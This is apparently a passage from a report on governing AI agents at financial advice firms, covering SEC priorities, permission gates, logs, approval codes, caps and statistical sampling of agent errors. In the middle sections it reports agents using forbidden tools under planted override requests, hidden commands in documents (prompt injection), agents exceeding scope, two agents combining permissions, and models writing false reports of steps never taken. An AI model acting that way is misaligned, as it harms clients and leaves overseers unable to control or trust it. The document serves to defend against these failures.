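On 23 October 2026 the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal 2027, which guide its inspections of firms. The priorities include investment advisers' recommendations and compliance programmes, and emerging technologies such as "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI.

Examiners will assess whether firms describe their technology fairly and accurately, whether operations and controls match firms' disclosures to investors, and whether algorithms produce advice that fits investors' profiles or stated strategies. National Law Review describes these as tests of firms' use of AI in general. Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) and Dechert's *SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) connect them to reviews of automated advice and related tools. The narrower reading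 is probably right, because the previous year's priorities used nearly the same tests for automated investment technology, according to ArentFox Schiff's *2026 SEC Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers*. Those earlier priorities also included controls to ensure that advice met the firm's obligations to investors, including older investors.

On that reading, the tests apply most directly to a small group, since only 10% of the firms in the Investment Adviser Association's survey allowed client-facing or external uses of AI. But Mayer Brown reports that examiners will also review policies for monitoring AI in back-office work, trading and compliance with Regulation Best Interest. WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) advises firms that use AI in recommendations to be ready to show how the AI operates within their existing supervision and compliance. None of the three tests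 requires a person to have approved each piece of advice.

At the 40-advisor firm, an examiner could compare the brochure's statement about alerts with a list of last month's closed alerts and who closed them. To check whether advice fits clients' profiles, the examiner might ask why the firm recommended a sale that cut the retired client's bonds to 29% of her portfolio when her target is 40%. To answer, the firm would need the advisor's reasons from decision 6, which a general policy on human oversight wouldn't contain.

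The list no longer includes exaggerated claims about AI, known as AI-washing, as a separate item, as the law firm K&L Gates notes in National Law Review's *United States* (2026). The test of fair and accurate descriptions still covers them. The SEC also plans to use AI in its own examinations, though according to Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026), it has not named the tools or said when it will deploy them. Software that can search thousands of documents could make it much easier to notice when a firm's brochure doesn't match its approval logs.

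### When policy, software and practice disagree

A complete register can still be wrong about who decides. Suppose it lists Pruitt, who took over as supervisor in January, as the person who approves payments, but nobody updated the cash system, which still accepts approvals only from her predecessor. He has moved to another job and is hard to reach, so an experienced assistant approves payments under his login to keep them moving.

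*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, August 2026) treats this mismatch as the central problem in giving decisions to AI agents. It describes authority in five domains: people's roles and influence, business vocabulary, formal processes, software permissions, and events in the outside world. Different teams maintain these on different schedules, so they gradually become inconsistent.

In Shariff's hypothetical example, a consumer goods business requires a regional director's approval for discounts above 10%, but sales staff still take difficult cases to the previous director, whom they trust. The pricing system may also still list that person as the approver. Sales and finance calculate the discount differently, so they can disagree about whether a deal exceeds 10%. Staff approve urgent deals by phone or email and complete the official record afterwards. The effect of a discount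 on profits becomes visible only long after the deal is done.

Shariff argues that people have compensated for such gaps because they know whom to ask, while an agent follows whichever version somebody configured. In the tax-bill case, the agent would send the $180,000 request to Pruitt's predecessor, and the client might miss her deadline. But the agent's rigidity could also help, because a request that stalls on the first day exposes an outdated permission that staff might otherwise work around for years.

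Shariff proposes measuring the gap by comparing decision logs with emails and other traces of what happened, mapping who contacts whom, and asking staff whom they would consult. The results feed into a score called the DNA-Coefficient. Shariff has not yet tested the method, and a 40-advisor firm can manage without a score. It could take 30 recent transfers and write down three names for each: the approver listed in the register on that date, whoever the software would have accepted, and the person who actually decided. It should also compare the time of each approval with the time the cash left, since an approval entered afterwards didn't control the transfer. If a mismatch affects 5% of transfers, a sample of 30 has about a one-in-five chance of missing it, so the firm should repeat the check.

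When the names differ, someone has to choose which version to keep, which may not be the register, and correct the others. The assistant may know the clients best and deserve the formal role, with proper training and her own login, or the firm may have good reason to insist on Pruitt. Shariff would accept a divergence score only after people from the business, technical and governance sides had each confirmed it, because each can spot a different kind of failure. The firm could check register entries the same way. The head of operations would confirm that an entry describes how staff work, the person who runs the software would confirm that the permissions match, and the compliance officer would check it against the procedures and the brochure.

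## Enforcing the limits in software and supervision

Under the register entry for decision 9, the AI agent may prepare the bond sale and the cash transfer but may not release either. It could still release them if the firm has given it full access to the order system and only instructed it not to use the release function, but not if its login excludes that function.

### An instruction, a check or no permission

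A language model receives its standing instructions as text before it starts a task. A sentence such as "Never release an order" takes seconds to write, and the model usually follows it. But other text can also influence the model, including an email that appears to come from the chief operating officer. Somebody could hide a command in the PDF of a client's tax bill, a trick that security researchers call *prompt injection*.

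Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using tools outside their role. In one, a supposed finance chief told an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay a $5,000 refund. Even when the instructions listed the permitted tools and banned all others, the models chose a forbidden tool in 4% to 37% of the tasks, depending on the model. When Uppala's software hid the forbidden tools, the models couldn't choose them, so the rate fell to zero. Hiding them added less than two milliseconds. The rates are probably too high for everyday work, because two of the three models were small and the test made them pick a tool every time. Uppala also tried only one wording of the instructions. A better one might work more often, but a firm still couldn't tell from the wording how often it would fail. *From Alignment to Access Control*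 (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" policies and recommends hard enforcement wherever a firm can define its policy precisely.

One form of hard enforcement is a separate program that inspects each action the agent attempts and refuses those that break a rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes such a program, built at the company Corners and tested on simulated customer service. On a strict reading of an airline's written policy, the program cut the share of an agent's booking changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. On a looser reading of one clause about confirmation, the share without the program was 36.8%. In a simulated shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. With the program, the airline agent also attempted 116 changes instead of 353, but completed no fewer tasks.

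Someone has to turn a policy into rules before software can enforce it, and Yu and colleagues used a language model for this. The model turned a requirement to identify the customer before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools for identifying customers. Automatic tests repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules for structural faults like this one. An advisory firm could make the same mistake by blocking all messages to a client until she consents, which would also block the request for consent.

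Even a sound rule blocks some legitimate work. In a banking test, planted commands to pay an attacker succeeded 46.5% of the time without the gate and never with it. But the gate also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. Without an attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, although with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. In the tax-bill case, the same rule might block a payment directly to the tax office until a person had verified the account.

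The checking program can be a language model, which can read a whole conversation and judge whether the client really agreed. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a competing design of this kind, and it made their simulations take 74% longer. A language model used as a checker can also make mistakes. Agents exceeded their authorised scope in developers' own tests in 2026, and CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that such incidents have made policymakers more worried about AI systems getting round safeguards.

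| Method | What it stops | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Most ordinary mistakes | Persuasive requests, hidden commands, misreadings | Almost nothing to write, but nobody can rely on it alone |
| Check by fixed rules | Every attempt that breaks a working rule | Bad choices that the rules allow | Writing and testing the rules; some refusals of proper work |
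| Check by another AI | Some breaches that no simple rule describes | Whatever the second model misjudges | Slower work and a fee for each check |
| No permission | The action itself, whatever the model produces | Bad proposals that a person then carries out | A person has to do the work |

For decision 9, a firm should use the last method for the release and fixed rules for the preparation. Neither improves the agent's proposals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) includes a proof that no model output can trigger a forbidden action if the gate works correctly and every action passes through it. The paper describes this as a guarantee about what the system authorises, not how the model behaves, so an agent that can't move money could still recommend the IRA withdrawal that costs the client $57,000 in tax.

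### FINRA's observations on agents

No US securities rule requires a firm to use any of these methods. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its December 2025 oversight report, suggests that firms consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where a person should oversee it, and how to track and restrict its actions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version the firm used and when.

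Ruppert, who co-leads FINRA's work on generative AI, described in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026) what the regulator had learned from talks with numerous brokerages that had begun to explore several types of agent. He warned that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision assumes. An experienced clerk would probably find it odd if a client who had banked in the same town for 30 years wanted $180,000 sent abroad, but an agent might not react unless somebody had written a rule about it.

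The post doesn't give the number of firms or any error rates. According to its disclaimer, it creates no new requirements or interpretations of existing ones, and firms keep all their existing obligations. A brokerage therefore doesn't break a rule just because its agent has no daily cap. But if the agent sent out too much money, the missing cap could help show that the brokerage had failed to supervise its business reasonably.

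International guidance is slightly more specific. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's report on the FSB's final guidance of October 2026. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) gives transactions above certain thresholds as an example from the non-binding draft.

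### From permissions to logs

Lisa Salvi of Schwab told Burton in an interview that reading, writing and deleting data are "all very different things". For decision 9, the agent has to read the client's holdings, recorded consent, open orders and verified bank details, and write draft orders. It has no reason to delete anything or to change her bank details. If it could change them, comparing the transfer with her record would prove nothing, because the agent could have altered both.

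Read access also carries a risk. An agent that can read all 4,000 client files can leak them all, so the firm should give it access only to the file of the client whose case it is handling. Some older client databases may not be able to restrict access to individual files. The firm then needs a small program between the agent and the database that passes on only permitted requests.

**A separate identity for each agent:** If an agent works under an advisor's login, it can do everything she can, and the records will show her as the person who did it. If the agent has its own login, the firm can see what it did and block it without locking her out. The firm can do this without treating the agent as a member of staff. According to CNA, the FSB's draft suggested regarding AI agents as "synthetic employees", but the final version dropped the idea and warned that agents may interpret their goals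 in unexpected ways.

Separate identities protect the firm less if agents can pass work to each other. An agent that may only search accounts could send a sell request to one that drafts orders, and together they can do what neither login allows alone. Uppala notes that hiding tools doesn't solve this. The order agent should therefore accept requests only from named people or from a case with the client's consent on file. The firm also has to know who holds the agents' login details. If the supplier stores them, a thief who breaks into the supplier's systems gets the agents' permissions. Yet Shaw (2026) says in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few advisory firms have clear policies on suppliers' cybersecurity.

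An order system can treat "create a draft" and "release" as separate rights and give an AI agent only the first. *The Rules for Self-Driving Money*, from Fintech Takes, describes a similar framework by the trade group FDATA that divides financial agents' work into reading, instructing and transacting. Separating the rights can still fail if the agent operates a computer with mouse clicks, as some now do, because it could click the release button on a screen that Neil Garrity in operations has left open. Releasing an order should therefore require something the agent doesn't have, such as a physical security key that Garrity touches each time.

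An approval should cover only the order the approver saw. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, UK rules on approving electronic payments, the payer must see the amount and the recipient, and the approval code must be specific to both. Changing either one makes the code invalid. These rules don't govern approvals inside an advice firm, but the firm can copy the method. Its software calculates a code from the amount, account and recipient when the supervisor approves the order, then calculates it again just before release. If any of these details has changed, the codes differ and the order goes back. Each approval should also work only once, or the agent's draft could go out twice.

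The approval screen has to show the order itself, because a supervisor who reads only the agent's summary may approve something different from what the system will send. The payment rules allow one code for a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total and the recipients. But swapping the amounts of a $150,000 payment and a $15,000 payment in the same batch would change neither the total nor the list of recipients, so an advice firm should make the code depend on every line of the batch.

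**Caps per client and per day** limit the damage when every other control has failed. If a firm normally pays out $800,000 a day and sets a daily cap of $1.5 million, a faulty agent or a stolen login could send out at most $1.5 million that day before someone had to step in. In the week before the April tax deadline, legitimate requests might reach the cap by lunchtime, so a named person has to be able to raise it in advance for a few days. The cash system should keep the running total and check each payment against it, because if two copies of an agent did the check at the same moment, both could find room for a payment when there was room for only one.

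**A stop control** should cancel the agent's login, because a message telling the agent to stop is just another instruction. It should also hold any drafts the agent has prepared. Orders that have reached the broker need a separate cancellation, and nobody can stop a completed sale. Anyone in operations should be able to use the control, but only the agent's named owner should be able to reverse it. People will hesitate to stop an agent if they have no other way to get the work done. According to The Paypers, the FCA expects firms to maintain fallback options for their AI systems. For decision 9, this could simply be a form that Garrity fills in by hand.

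The order and cash systems should write the log of what the AI agent does, and the agent should have no permission to change it. The agent's own account isn't reliable, because a language model can write a convincing report of a step it never took. US brokerages already have to keep their required records either in storage that nobody can rewrite or with an audit trail from which they can recreate the original. The log should include attempts that the systems blocked. If an agent tried to release an order ten times last night and failed each time, the client lost nothing, but somebody should find out why it tried. The Paypers reports that the FCA wants firms' incident reporting to cover significant AI near-misses as well as failures.

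### Releasing the $180,000

Suppose the client has agreed to sell 184 bonds, each with a face value of $1,000, at a price of at least 98% of that value. The sale will bring in at least $180,320, ignoring interest and trading costs. Any surplus stays in her account.

| Step | Who or what does it | What the software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft the sale | The agent | The bonds, the number and the minimum price must match her recorded consent |
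| 2. Approve the sale | Joan Pruitt, supervisor, because the total is above $100,000 | The approval covers this order only and expires at the end of the day |
| 3. Release the sale | Garrity, with his security key | Pruitt's approval must still match the order, and Garrity can't be the person who approved it |
| 4. Draft the transfer, once the sale has settled | The agent | The bank details come from the verified record, and the account must be in the client's name |
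| 5. Approve the transfer | Pruitt | The approval covers $180,000, this account and this recipient |
| 6. Call the client to confirm the bank details | Garrity | Nothing, except that he must record the call before he can continue |
| 7. Release the transfer | Garrity, with his key | The payment must match the approval and fit under the caps |

If the price falls to 98.5 after Pruitt's approval, the sale still brings in $181,240 and goes ahead. If it falls to 97, the minimum price blocks the sale, which would have left the client $1,520 short. Selling 186 bonds would now raise enough, and the agent can draft that order at once. But neither Pruitt's approval nor the client's consent covers the new order, so the advisor has to ask the client again.

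A firm could avoid this delay by asking the client at the start to agree to sell a few extra bonds. The drawback is small. If she agrees to 186 and they sell at a price of 100, she ends up with $6,000 more in cash than she needed. This is simpler than letting the agent add bonds until it reaches $180,000, because the agent would then be choosing how much to sell, which only the client may do in a non-discretionary account.

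Suppose the price has fallen to 97 and the advisor is on a long flight. The software should treat silence as a refusal, however close the deadline is. After two hours, say, it can send the case to the stand-in the firm named for that advisor in the register. The agent shouldn't be able to pick the stand-in, because it might pick whoever approves fastest. The stand-in has to read the file and form her own view, which could take half an hour, before she calls the client. If Pruitt is away as well, Paul Reddy can approve the new order, but the system must then stop him from releasing it.

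Steps 5 to 7 might take Pruitt two minutes and Garrity ten, which would cost $30 at the earlier rate of $150 an hour. The firm could save most of that by letting the agent release the cash within a cap, but it would lose the call in step 6, which guards against altered bank details. Even if the software requires the call, it can't make Garrity handle it properly.

### Arca's agents

The wealth management company Arca says it has built its service around limits of this kind. Its lead AI engineer, Aman Singh, said in Latent Space's interview *Agents Prompt People*, published on 31 October 2026, that agents only analyse and propose solutions, while a human advisor handles trading and every other movement of money. He described the restrictions as "fully deterministic", meaning that fixed software rules enforce them and no model decides whether they apply. Neely (2026) summarises the same interview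 in *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* and adds that the agents can't sell a client's holdings or write to the client. Neely gives preparing a plan to fund a tax bill as one example of the agents' work.

A task at Arca can take up to ten days and be handed over many times, so the company keeps a memory for each client that covers what has happened, what comes next and who is responsible for it. When the plan is ready, the agent asks a person to review it, adjust it and carry it out. According to Neely, a log records every change, whether a person or an agent made it. Arca also restricts the code its agents write for calculations. Singh said its systems translate the code into a strict format and discard the original, so the agent's code never runs directly on client data.

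This is stricter in one respect than the assignments for the tax-bill case, which let the agent ask the client for her consent. At Arca, an advisor would have to send that request. This takes a few more minutes, but it prevents an agent from sending one client's figures to another or describing the sale wrongly in a message nobody has read.

All of this comes from the company, which had recently raised $48.5 million and has good reason to present its design as safe. It gives no figures for blocked attempts or for errors in the plans, and no outsider appears to have tested the limits. Neely likes that the limits don't depend on anyone's attention late on the ninth day, and he also asks who checks what never reaches the advisor.

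### What software can't enforce

An advisor can bypass every control described here by photographing a client's statement with her own phone and uploading it to a chatbot. AI tools on personal phones will be no easier to control than unapproved messaging has been. Since 2021, the SEC has charged more than 100 firms because staff discussed business on unapproved messaging channels, often on their own phones, and nearly all of those firms had policies against it.

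A firm can detect some of this, though none of the methods described here would reveal the photograph. Its network logs show which AI websites staff visit from office computers, and its email system lists the outside apps that have permission to read an advisor's messages. Other software can block anyone from pasting account numbers into a web page. Supervisors can also compare written advice with the approved tool's log. If an advisor sends out twice as many detailed plans as her colleagues but has hardly used the approved tool since March, her supervisor should ask how she writes them. The difference doesn't prove anything, because she may simply be fast.

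Instructions given by telephone are a different problem, because the firm's records are wrong until someone enters them. Suppose the client agrees to the sale on Monday, then calls her advisor on Tuesday morning to say that her son may lend her the money instead. Her consent is still on file, so the order passes every check and the bonds are sold. The advisor must be able to block all releases for a client with one click during the call. The firm can let anyone place such a hold, since an unnecessary one usually causes only a delay.

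If Pruitt calls Garrity and tells him to send the cash now because she will approve it tonight, the system will block the transfer. But if he has borrowed her key, the system can't distinguish his approval from hers. A supervisor may catch both kinds of mistake by comparing a sample of recorded calls with the orders that followed. If the firm doesn't record calls, it can at least send the client a written note of her request so that she can object.

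A supplier's update can change what an agent proposes without changing its permissions. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' actions can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts". Software can block any tool that is not on the firm's approved list. It can also suspend an agent whose model version differs from the one in the register, but an unannounced update on 10 April would then halt the firm's work in its busiest week. This check would also miss changes to the instructions around a model, which the supplier may alter without changing the version number.

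The agent's judgment can also get worse while its orders still pass the checks. After an update, it might start leaving outside savings off its shortlists, but each order would still match the client's consent, stay under the caps and send the money to the right account. The FCA found firms that had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers. In the talk that IT Brew covered, FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, similarly warned that "it's very easy to let the model get away from you". A supervisor can watch for this by tracking a few simple figures, such as how often the agent proposes taking money from an IRA. If that share jumps from 5% to 15% in the week after an update, she should suspend the agent before looking for the reason.

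## Testing the limits and changing them

At first, a person at the firm has to confirm each alert closure the AI agent proposes (decision 10 in the tax-bill case). After a few months, somebody will ask whether this is still worth the time. To answer, the firm needs to know how often the agent is wrong. It also has to keep checking this after changing the assignment, because the agent may get worse.

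UK firms seem to check AI systems more before launch than afterwards. Legal 500 reports that, in the Bank of England and FCA survey, controls on data risks before launch were more common than ongoing monitoring and review. For suppliers' systems that firms rated as highly material, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. According to National Law Review, the FCA found that some firms accepted such assurances without testing them.

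### What each measure can hide

Suppose a firm's monitoring software raises 2,000 alerts a month, and the agent sends 400 to a person and closes the other 1,600. A supervisor who reads only the 400 might find that 388 needed attention, which makes the agent look 97% accurate. But if 32 of the closed alerts also needed attention, the agent missed nearly 8% of the 420 that did, and the supervisor wouldn't know. The firm therefore has to review a random sample of the closed alerts too.

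| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a random sample of finished work | How often the agent is wrong | Rare errors, and errors that the checker also misses |
| Closed cases that a person should have seen | Whether the agent escalates enough | Problems that never raised an alert |
| Blocked attempts to exceed permissions | Whether the agent tries to act outside its role | Bad choices within its permissions |
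| Corrections by advisors | Which mistakes recur | Mistakes nobody noticed, and corrections that made things worse |
| Complaints | Harm that clients have noticed | Harm they don't know about yet |
| Near-misses | Faults that someone caught in time | Whatever staff don't report |

Corrections are more useful if advisors give a reason. Tsipursky suggests a few categories, such as stale data, missing client context, an unsuitable product or a conflict with policy. If advisors keep correcting old product information, the firm should probably fix the source of that information before blaming the model. If they keep adding facts like the $60,000 that the client promised her daughter, the firm needs better meeting notes.

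A month without blocked attempts may mean the agent stayed within its role, or that the log stopped working. A technician can test the log by making a forbidden request under the agent's login and checking that it was recorded. A sudden rise in near-miss reports may only mean that staff have become more willing to report. Complaints arrive late, if at all, and the retired client can't complain about a closed alert she never heard of.

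### May the agent close routine alerts alone?

If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. A sample of 300 without errors would therefore be unlikely if the rate were 1% or higher, and the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample has no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. If the firm finds one error in its 300 cases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and it would need roughly 470 cases in total, with no second error, to get back below 1%.

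These figures assume the checker notices every error. If she catches only half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the true rate is below about 2%. She should therefore open the client's file and decide what to do with the alert before she sees the agent's reason for closing it. At five minutes each, 300 such checks cost $3,750 and 3,000 cost $37,500. The firm can use its planted errors to estimate how many she misses.

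Whether a 1% error rate is acceptable depends on the alert. By the earlier calculation, a $5 confirmation pays for itself at that rate when a missed alert could cost more than $1,000. At 0.1%, the threshold rises to $10,000. Wrongly closing an alert about a brief dip in cash after a scheduled payment might cost the client a small fee. The alert about the retired client's bonds could cost her $21,600, so even 3,000 cases without an error wouldn't justify removing the person from that decision.

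The firm also has to test each type of alert separately. Of 300 randomly chosen closures, perhaps only 15 concern a client's mix of investments. Even if none of those 15 is wrong, the true error rate for that type could be as high as about 18%. The agent could therefore start closing low-cash alerts alone after 300 checks of them find no errors, while a person still confirms every closure that concerns the mix of investments.

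If there are 600 low-cash alerts a month, the firm saves $3,000 a month by no longer confirming them. It should still check about 25 a week, which costs roughly $1,350 a month. At 200 alerts a month, the checks would cost more than the firm saved. For alerts this simple, an ordinary program that matches the low balance to a scheduled payment may be better than an AI agent.

After an agent fails a test, the firm should find the cause and fix it before drawing a new sample. If the firm just repeats the test until the agent passes, the agent may pass by chance. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean sample each time, so a firm that tests it once a month for a year has about a 45% chance of getting at least one clean sample.

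### When the result expires

A clean sample is evidence about one version of the agent, working for particular clients in a particular market. The most obvious thing that can change is the model. National Law Review reports that one firm had to redesign its product because the underlying model was retired. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA recommends contract rights to notice of model updates. With enough notice, the firm can run its 300 stored cases through the new version and have someone review each case where the answer differs. This takes little effort and finds many faults, but the firm also needs a fresh sample, because the old cases may not include what clients are doing now.

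A change in a firm's clients can raise the agent's error rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent is wrong on 0.2% of ordinary alerts but on 4% of those that involve a withdrawal. If withdrawal alerts make up 5% of the total, its overall error rate is 0.39%. If the firm then takes over a practice with many retired clients and withdrawal alerts rise to 25% of the total, the error rate nearly triples, to 1.15%.

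Market changes can be worse because they cause many errors at once. In a quiet month, the firm might see 80 alerts about clients' investment mix, but a sharp fall in share prices could produce 1,000 in a week. The agent may never have handled such a market, and if it wrongly decides that the fall is enough to explain one alert, it may close hundreds for the same reason.

The weekly sample of 25 catches large changes fairly quickly. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the firm has a 72% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and a 92% chance within two. If the rate rises to only 2%, the chance of finding one in the first week is 40%. *Agents of Change* (2026), by the industry body techUK, lists "behavioural drift" among the governance problems that firms are still working on.

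Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026) that agentic systems require continuous, conditional assurance, according to The Paypers (2026). The accounts of her speech don't define the phrase. A sensible reading is that the firm has to keep collecting evidence after launch, and that its approval of an agent lasts only while the conditions it was based on still hold. For decision 10, those conditions would include the model version, the settings, the types of alert and the client group.

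The speech doesn't tell firms how many cases to check or how often. In similar guidance on consumer law, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses to have people regularly oversee customer-facing agents and to keep checking the agents' performance after deployment, Legal 500 reports.

### Three ways to change an assignment

A firm can extend an agent's authority in stages as good results accumulate. In Connect Money's *Earned Autonomy, Not Auto-Pilot*, Brooke Juniper describes an AI that first summarises meetings, then recommends actions, then drafts messages for approval, and may eventually take limited actions by itself. She says advisors evaluate AI the way they would a new hire. Juniper runs TIFIN Sage, which sells AI tools to advisors, so her company stands to gain if firms reach the later stages. Even so, she would leave the final decision with the advisor on matters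 of suitability and fiduciary judgment.

The comparison with a new hire is only partly right, because a supplier can replace a model overnight, and the firm would then be relying on a record that belongs to a different model. Success at one stage may also be a poor guide to the next, since an agent that has drafted 500 good letters hasn't yet had to decide whether to send one.

Extending the AI's role in stages also depends on having enough cases. Tsipursky, who advises companies on AI, recommends reviewing two weeks of human corrections before expanding a workflow. If the firm's advisors prepare 60 investment reviews in that time, a perfect record shows only that the error rate is probably below 5%. That may be enough to continue a trial, but it is not enough to let the AI act alone on anything expensive.

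Much of the case for extending AI's authority in stages comes from suppliers and consultants. The FCA, which has nothing to sell, suggests trying new tools on low-risk uses before full deployment, according to Mondaq. But the FCA's paper collects examples of practice and doesn't compare firms that extended authority in stages with firms that didn't. One NZ's small trial groups are a real example, but the account of them relies heavily on the company.

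There is also little experience of the later stages to study. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

Driver licensing offers some independent evidence. Many places bar new drivers from driving at night or carrying young passengers until they have had some practice, and studies have generally found fewer crashes among young drivers under such schemes. But these schemes lift restrictions mainly with age and time, and they keep beginners off the road when driving is most dangerous. The findings therefore support starting with limited authority more than the idea that a good record at one stage predicts a good record at the next.

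A simpler approach is to fix each assignment and review it on set dates. Staff always know who decides, and nobody has to defend the arrangement every month against pressure to automate more. This suits decisions that the firm doesn't expect to reassign, such as whether a recommendation is in the client's best interest. Mills also expects that some uses of AI won't progress to full autonomy. The weakness is delay, because if a supplier's update introduces a fault in January and the next review is in June, the fault affects clients for five months.

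Automatically reducing the AI's authority after an incident deals with that delay. The Bank of England has referred to the need for kill switches to protect markets from system-wide harm by autonomous agents, according to Burges Salmon. An advice firm can use a milder version that moves one decision from "AI acts" back to "AI advises", so that the agent still sorts alerts but a person confirms each closure. Staff may stop reporting mistakes if every report means more work for them. The triggers should therefore rely mainly on sampled errors and system logs, and a near-miss that someone volunteers should be investigated before any reduction.

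The best arrangement for decision 10 combines all three approaches. Giving the AI more authority should require evidence and a person's decision, but reducing that authority should not require a meeting or proof of what went wrong.

| Change | Rule for low-cash alerts |
|---|---|
| Extend | After 300 clean checks of this type, the named owner may let the agent close them alone, if the compliance officer agrees |
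| Keep | Staff check 25 closed alerts a week, and the owner reviews the assignment every six months |
| Reduce | A person confirms every closure again if a wrong one costs a client more than $1,000, checkers find two errors within four weeks, the model or settings change, or the weekly number of alerts doubles |
| Restore | The owner decides once the firm knows the cause and has a fresh clean sample |

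These triggers will sometimes raise false alarms. If the true error rate were 0.5%, which the firm might accept for low-cash alerts, checkers would still find two or more errors in about 9% of four-week periods. A false alarm adds about 20 hours of confirmations for each month it lasts. The compliance officer's agreement is useful because the owner may be under pressure to save those hours. According to Mondaq, the FCA wants compliance and other control functions to have the expertise to challenge AI use and the authority to intervene.

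### Reporting failures and near-misses

Rusu also said that the FCA's existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, Legal 500 reports. She noted that the AI minister had recognised near-miss reporting for AI agents as a national security priority, and added, "It is a regulatory priority too." The accounts include no start date or test for what counts as significant. UK firms already have to tell the FCA about anything it would reasonably expect to be told about, so they probably have to report some AI failures now.

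Suppose the agent wrongly closes the alert about the retired client's bonds, and a checker finds the mistake a week later, before prices move, so nobody has lost money. One such alert is unlikely to be significant to a regulator, but the same rule may have closed 300 others. The firm should still record the near-miss and search for similar closures, because it can't judge the significance until it knows how many clients the fault affected.

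Technology companies have drafted a more detailed scheme for themselves. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send a confidential report to a body called SAFE within four business days. A preliminary factual report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Members would also report certain near-misses, and the draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

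Advice firms could copy the proposal's rule on evidence, although the proposal isn't aimed at them. Under that rule, members would preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its tool use, and its permissions and login details. A firm that routinely deletes AI drafts after 90 days should stop the deletion as soon as someone reports an incident, or it may lose the draft that explains the mistake.

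### How authority shifts without a decision

All these rules depend on somebody deciding to change an assignment, but an agent can gain authority while its register entry stays the same. The law firm quoted by Mondaq thinks the FCA is likely to expect more of firms as they give AI more autonomy, so a firm that doesn't notice an agent's added authority may also fall short of what the FCA expects.

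**Quicker approvals.** A person who confirms an agent's alert closures may spend two minutes on each in January and 15 seconds in June. She still has formal authority, but the agent now decides most of the alerts in practice. The firm can see this in her approval times and in batches of 50 alerts confirmed within the same minute. Speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, because people get faster with practice. If she also catches a smaller share of planted errors than before, the firm should cut her workload or change the review.

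**Wider default settings.** Suppose a technician raises the threshold for alerts about bonds from 5 to 12 percentage points during a busy week. The retired client's bonds are about 11 points below their target, so her account no longer triggers an alert. Since the agent has no alert to close, a sample of closed alerts won't reveal the problem. Signs include a sudden drop in alerts and a settings file that differs from the version in the register. The firm should also check a few accounts each month that raised no alerts.

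Losing staff can leave the remaining reviewers little choice but to rely more on the agent, even though nobody has decided they should. Confirming 1,600 closures takes about 53 hours a month, or about two minutes each. If two people share the work and one leaves, the other may have only 30 hours for it, or just over a minute per alert. The signs are more cases per reviewer, a growing backlog and stand-ins who approve more than the people they stand in for.

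Staff cuts can also make the change hard to reverse. Automatically reducing the agent's authority works only if staff have time to take the decisions back and still know how to make them. Outside suppliers create a similar problem. Many firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey considered their cloud providers critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them, according to Lewis Silkin. An advice firm can test its own fallback by suspending the agent for one day each quarter and having staff handle its alerts. If they can't finish the day's alerts, the firm needs to train or hire people before it gives the agent more authority.
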